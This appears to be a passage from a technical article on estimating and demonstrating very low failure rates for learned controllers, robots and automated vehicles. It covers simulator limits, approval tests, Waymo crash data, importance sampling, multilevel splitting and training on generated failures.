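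For such a robot, the number of hours is no longer the main obstacle. The remaining problem is that the test measures the failure rate in the simulator. In the earlier braking example, an unusually slippery floor caused one violation in 10,000 hours. If the simulator's floor is never that slippery, three billion hours without a violation will give an upper bound of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but the real rate will be 100,000 times higher. Running the simulator for longer will lower the bound further but won't bring it closer to the real rate.

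Littlewood and Strigini warned more generally that a prediction from testing holds only if the test cases are statistically representative of actual use, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a reliability for another. To claim $10^{-7}$ per hour for a real robot, engineers would need evidence from outside the simulator, such as maintenance records or operating experience, that all the causes of failure missing from the simulator together contribute less than that rate. Methods that steer a simulator towards rare failures can greatly reduce the computing time, but they don't provide this evidence.

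Simulated hours are still useful for rejecting policies. A violation in the simulator is evidence of a flaw if the situation could occur in practice, and a day of simulation on one GPU would expose most policies that fail once in 10,000 hours.

### Approval tests for learned controllers

Recent work on approving learned controllers uses much looser limits. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, trained controllers to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle in two dimensions. A landing counts as safe if position, speed, angle and ground contact are all within set bounds. They approve a controller if, given the test results, there is at least a 95% probability that it lands safely at least 95% of the time. They start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible before testing, and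 allow between 30 and 100 test landings.

They tested 12 controllers, saved at different stages of training. The rule rejected nine, approved one and left two undecided after 100 landings. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely 95.7% of the time. It would have been approved if that score had been treated as its true success rate, but the probability that its true rate met the 95% requirement was only 57%.

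The approved controller had a success rate of 99%. Jiang and Yang report that it passed after 74 landings, which is hard to reconcile with their rule, under which a controller should pass after 58 landings with no failures or 92 with a single early failure. The rule is also slightly more lenient than it sounds, because it checks the results after every landing and stops as soon as they are good enough. A controller with a true success rate just below 95% would pass about 8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave a systematic check of such errors to future work.

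The figure of 58 is close to the 60 that the rule of three gives for a 5% failure limit. For a limit of one unsafe landing in a billion, the rule gives about three billion landings, all of them safe.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, try to reduce the testing that each new policy needs. They work with two simulated industrial processes, a paper mill and a standard chemical plant model called Tennessee Eastman. Their method has three stages:

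1. It searches for the conditions, such as sensor noise or delay, at which the policy changes from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour. This takes about 152 simulated runs per policy.
2. A neural network uses the results to estimate how often the policy would fail under a "deployment contract", a stated mixture of normal and stressful conditions.
3. The method adds a safety margin based on the network's errors on 500 other policies, whose failure rates Jang and colleagues measured separately.

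If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, the method approves the policy. If the estimate alone exceeds 5%, it rejects the policy. Otherwise it abstains, and the plant keeps its conventional controller. In the experiments, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method approved or rejected 88.6% of policies.

The guarantee is weaker than this result. It allows at most a 10% probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved, averaged over all the policies the training procedure might produce. If the method approved only a fifth of policies, half of those could be unsafe without violating it. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 others and that the contract describes the real conditions. When Jang and colleagues shifted the conditions by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%.

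An episode in the paper mill represents eight hours. If each test scenario is one episode, the default limit of 5% allows a failure every 160 hours, or about $6 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour. That may be acceptable when a violation means paper of the wrong weight or moisture. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation or medical devices. The limit would also be hard to tighten to $10^{-7}$ per hour, because testing whether the 500 other policies meet that target would take tens of millions of simulated hours per policy.

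### What a driverless fleet has demonstrated

Data from real operation avoid the question of whether a simulator is realistic. The largest body of evidence on automated driving comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has published an analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026. The figures show how low a failure rate a large fleet can demonstrate, but they describe a complete vehicle service and are not evidence about cost budgets or the training methods discussed above.

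Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction. This implies about 185 crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,026. For the 220 million miles up to March, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and EVwire put the difference at 45 crashes. That implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 48. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, separately counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

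The following table converts these figures to hours at an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour.

| Type of crash | Miles covered | Crashes | Miles per crash | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable to the police (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 780,000 | $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Any reported injury | 270 million | about 185 | 1.5 million | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Airbag deployed | 220 million | about 67 | 3.3 million | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
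| Serious injury or death | 220 million | about 3 | 73 million | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Three serious crashes in 11 million hours give a 95% upper bound of about $7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of them may have had nothing to do with its software. But the miles come from successive versions of that software, which raises the same problem as pooling seeds. Quartz (2026) also reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

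The comparison with human drivers needs far less evidence than an absolute target does. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as the human benchmark, the chance of seeing three serious crashes instead of the expected 48 would be practically zero. Demonstrating that the fleet meets the EU's indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours, or 600 million miles, without a death. At the 4 million miles a week that EVwire reports, the fleet would cover that distance in about three years. For $10^{-9}$ it would need 60 billion miles, which would take nearly 290 years.

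## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Estimating a policy's failure rate by plain sampling takes even longer than showing that the rate is below a limit. If a policy fails in a share $p$ of episodes and a tester runs $N$ of them, the typical relative error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{N p}} .$$

For small $p$, reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about $100/p$ episodes, enough to see about 100 failures. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses this formula to show why plain simulation is a poor way to measure the failure rate of a good automated driver. At a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, seeing 100 failures takes about a billion hours of driving. The graphics processor that could simulate 30 million hours in five months would need about 14 years.

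Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate a rare failure rate with thousands of times fewer episodes. Both methods produce failures far more often than normal use would, then correct the estimate for this.

### Making dangerous conditions common

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more frequent than they really are, then gives each failure a lower weight to match how rare its conditions are in reality. Let $x$ be everything random about an episode, such as the layout, the floor and the sensor noise. Let $P(x)$ be its true likelihood and $Q(x)$ its likelihood in the test. The estimate is

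$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, F(x_i),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the floor is slippery in one episode out of 10,000. The hazard robot commits a violation in 10% of those episodes and never on a dry floor, so its failure probability is $10^{-5}$. Plain sampling would need 10 million episodes to estimate this to within 10%. The tester instead makes the floor slippery in half of 2,000 episodes and sees about 100 violations. Each has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002/2000 = 10^{-5}$. The error is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer episodes.

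The formula is correct on average for any $Q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a single test can be badly wrong. Suppose glare also blinds the robot's sensor in one episode out of 10,000, and 20% of those episodes end in a violation. The true failure probability is now $3 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester who hasn't thought of glare leaves it at its natural frequency. About 98 in 100 such tests will contain no glare failure on a dry floor and will give an estimate near $10^{-5}$, a third of the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the other two, a single glare failure with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to about $10^{-3}$, more than 30 times the true value.

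*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports it for a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. Random disturbances topple the pendulum to the left or right in about two of every 100,000 runs. A standard method for choosing $Q$ learned to topple it to one side only. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates were 54% too low on average but differed from one another by only about 5% of the true value, so repeating the test would have made a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

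Delecki and colleagues' own sampler chooses each disturbance according to the system's current state, so it can push the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning. It found falls on both sides, and its average estimate was 4% too low. On three other systems, including collision avoidance for aircraft, its average estimate was within 6% of the true value.

Long episodes make $Q$ harder to choose, because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 7 in 10 billion. Mild distortions at every step can therefore make the weights so unequal that a few episodes determine the result.

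### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to choose a distribution of dangerous conditions. It does require a measure of how close each episode came to failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. The method breaks a rare failure into a chain of likelier events $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_K$, each of which includes the next, with the failure itself as $A_K$:

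$$P(A_K) = P(A_1)\, P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1}) .$$

For the hazard robot, a tester could simulate 1,000 episodes and record the robot's smallest distance to a hazard in each. Suppose the closest 100 all came within 60 cm. The probability of coming that close is then about 0.1. The tester discards the other 900 episodes and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the 100, for example with a little more sensor noise, rejecting any copy in which the robot stays more than 60 cm away. In the new set of 1,000, the closest 100 might come within 35 cm, so the probability of coming that close is about $0.1^2$, or 0.01. If the tester repeats this process and the closest 100 episodes in the sixth set all enter a hazard, the failure probability is about $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

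If the stages were independent, reaching an error of 10% would take about 5,400 episodes per stage, or 32,000 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. A failure probability of one in a billion would need nine stages and about 73,000 episodes. The actual number of episodes is higher because the altered copies resemble their originals, but it still grows slowly as failures become rarer. Norden and colleagues note that the relative variance increases with $\log(1/p)$ instead of $1/p$. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) discusses probabilities of $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-12}$, which includes the strictest aviation target converted to a 20-second episode.

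Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that uses neural networks to interpret camera images. In simulated highway traffic, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations plain sampling would need. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) found splitting more effective than importance sampling on several traffic rules, and warns that adaptive importance samplers can have unbounded error.

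Splitting can also miss failures, because every later episode descends from the ones that came closest to failure at an earlier stage. If the robot's brakes occasionally fail without warning, the episodes in which they do may look harmless until the last moment, and the tester may discard the conditions that lead to these failures. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and how widely the altered copies explore limit which kinds of failure the method finds.

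### Learning from weaker agents

A tester has to know roughly where the failures are to choose $Q$ well, but a good policy provides few examples. Agents trained by reinforcement learning fail much more often early in training, and developers already have records of those failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on these records to predict the agent's probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. They then tested the finished agent mainly where the network predicted a high probability of failure and weighted the results as above.

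They tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body that has to stay on its feet. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Compared with plain sampling, the network made the search for a first failure 198 times faster on one task and 3,100 times faster on the other. Estimating the failure probability took 14 and 34 times fewer episodes.

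The savings are smaller for estimation because a search needs to find only one failure of any kind, while an estimate must count every kind in the right proportion, so the tester must keep sampling conditions that the network predicts are safe. If the same savings held for an error of 10%, the humanoid agent would still need 320,000 to 790,000 episodes instead of 11 million.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those in which its earlier versions failed. This is plausible for a humanoid that is off balance at the start, but less plausible for mistakes that only a capable agent can make, such as losing control at a speed its earlier versions never reached.

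### Traffic that tests the car

A car's failures depend on what other drivers do throughout a trip, so starting conditions alone predict little about them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to challenge an automated car. Most simulated vehicles behaved like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, a neural network raised the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Changing only one vehicle's behaviour at a few moments keeps the weights from varying too much.

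The same rarity problem made this network hard to train, since hardly any simulated driving involves danger. Feng and colleagues removed every moment when no crash was possible in the near future and joined the rest. This discarded 99.8% of the steps in the basic experiment. On a related task, the same learning algorithm made no progress without this editing.

In natural traffic on a two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million tests, each 400 metres long. With the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 300 tests. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took an average of 91,000 tests with the trained traffic, 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic as a check, and the two estimates agreed within their precision. At the reported rate, those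 tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the check is not very precise.

They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that plain testing would take more than 20 million, so their method was about 100,000 times faster. However, the resulting estimate of roughly one crash in a million tests rests on little more than a hundred drives per track, and it is only as accurate as the virtual traffic.

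### The lowest estimates so far

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended these ideas to a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning, and estimated how often it fails to cross uneven ground. Using about 120,000 weighted runs per policy, it estimated that the best policy fails in 1.5 out of 10,000 runs. Plain sampling would have shown about 18 failures in 120,000 runs, so failures were still common enough to observe directly.

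The table compares the lowest failure probability in each study with a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour. The last column is only a rough guide because it is based on an assumed length of 20 seconds for every run and an assumed speed of 60 miles per hour for OpenPilot.

| Study | System | Lowest estimate | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norden and colleagues | OpenPilot | 1 in 1,250 miles | 480,000 |
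| He and colleagues | Four-legged robot | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per run | 260,000 |
| Delecki and colleagues | Pendulum controller | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ per run | 35,000 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Humanoid | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ per episode | 16,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Automated car | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ per 400 m | 280 |

For a target of $10^{-9}$, each multiple is 100 times larger. Also, the failures are falls and crashes of any severity, whereas the strictest targets are for deaths.

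The lowest failure rates in the table reflect the systems that the researchers chose. The techniques can in principle estimate lower rates, but those estimates are much harder to check. Feng and colleagues could compare their estimate with plain simulation because running 234 million short tests was feasible. Seeing 37 failures at the strictest aviation target would take 6.6 trillion 20-second episodes, so engineers would need some other reason to believe that the sampler had covered every important kind of failure.

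### What the weights cannot correct

A method can produce many failures while covering few kinds of failure. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks by adding errors to its perception of a car that cuts in ahead. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs but tended to repeat a single pattern of errors. A method based on a diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and much more likely to occur under the assumed errors. Five of the nine resulted from mistakes by the planner, and in the other four the truck could not physically have braked in time.

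These results are useful for debugging, but Warner and colleagues don't calculate a failure probability from them. Feng and colleagues observed a related problem when they let their network learn only from traffic it was already generating. The finished test underestimated the car's crash rate, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, which seemed to show progress.

Every estimate also depends on $P(x)$, the assumed likelihood of each condition. If the floor in the earlier example is actually slippery in one episode out of 1,000, not the assumed one in 10,000, the robot's failure probability is ten times the estimate, however many episodes the tester runs. When testers get better data, they can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulations. But for targets near $10^{-9}$, they would need to know the frequency of conditions so rare that they may have no records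 of them.

Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor errors by assuming an upper limit. Errors in the perceived position follow a bell curve whose width increases with distance. They argue that a sensor meeting this specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for errors that vary randomly from step to step, but less so for errors that persist. A badly aligned sensor could err by at least one standard deviation in the same direction for 50 steps on every trip, but the chance of this is about one in $10^{40}$ if errors at different steps are independent.

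The simulator can also leave out a cause of failure. For example, Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather. Using a real car on a test track removes some of the doubt, because its steering and brakes are real. The other vehicles were still virtual, so the tests could not measure how often the car's sensors would miss a real one.

### Training on failures made more frequent

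The same techniques could help with training, where costs provide less signal as violations become rare. Some methods try to learn more from the costs an agent has already incurred. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replays the most extreme outcomes more often and reports fewer violations than methods that limit the average cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates based on counting how often the cost exceeds a limit fail when this rarely happens. They instead use a bound based on the mean and variance of the cost, to which episodes under the limit also contribute. Neither method helps if no episode has ever had a cost.

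Near misses provide more data than crashes. Henry Liu, who co-authored the 2023 traffic study, says they occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses and crashes improved an automated vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. But even with a thousand near misses per crash, a system that crashes once in a billion hours would have a near miss only about once in a million hours.

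He and colleagues went further and used importance sampling to produce failures for training. Their four-legged robot walks over bumps and hollows up to 10 cm high or deep. A neural network learns from earlier runs which terrain is likely to make the robot fail, and the simulator presents that terrain more often. The training procedure resamples the resulting data to roughly restore the natural mix of terrain, then trains a specialist policy on the resampled data. During operation, the specialist takes over from the original policy only while the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

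The original policy failed in 3.58 runs out of 10,000. Further training on randomly chosen terrain lowered the rate to 3.57 at best. Three rounds of guided training reduced it to 2.48, and three more only to 2.43. He and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that the specialist took over more often, which cut the rate to 1.47 without further training.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling, because the guided and random versions also differed in their training settings and amount of data. A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison, using a robot arm that stacks cubes and inserts pegs while random forces disturb it. With the same settings in each round, 12 rounds of guided training reduced failures from 5.84% to 2.34%, compared with 3.36% for random training. Guided sampling seems to help, at least when failures are still fairly common.

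The four-legged robot's failure rate fell by a factor of 2.4. With runs of 20 seconds, reaching $10^{-7}$ per hour would take about 14 further reductions of that size, and the small gain in the last three rounds gives little reason to expect them. In matched test runs weighted towards difficult terrain, the new system succeeded in 681 where the original policy had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Liu calls this the "seesaw problem", in which training against one failure is followed by others.

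He and colleagues use the same risk network to choose the training terrain, to decide when the specialist takes over, and to select difficult terrain for the final test. The sampler keeps a small chance of picking any terrain, so any failure can in principle be found. But if the network wrongly rates a dangerous kind of terrain as safe, the specialist gets little practice on it, the original policy stays in control there, and the final test seldom includes it. Training a separate network for the test would make the same mistake less likely to affect all three.
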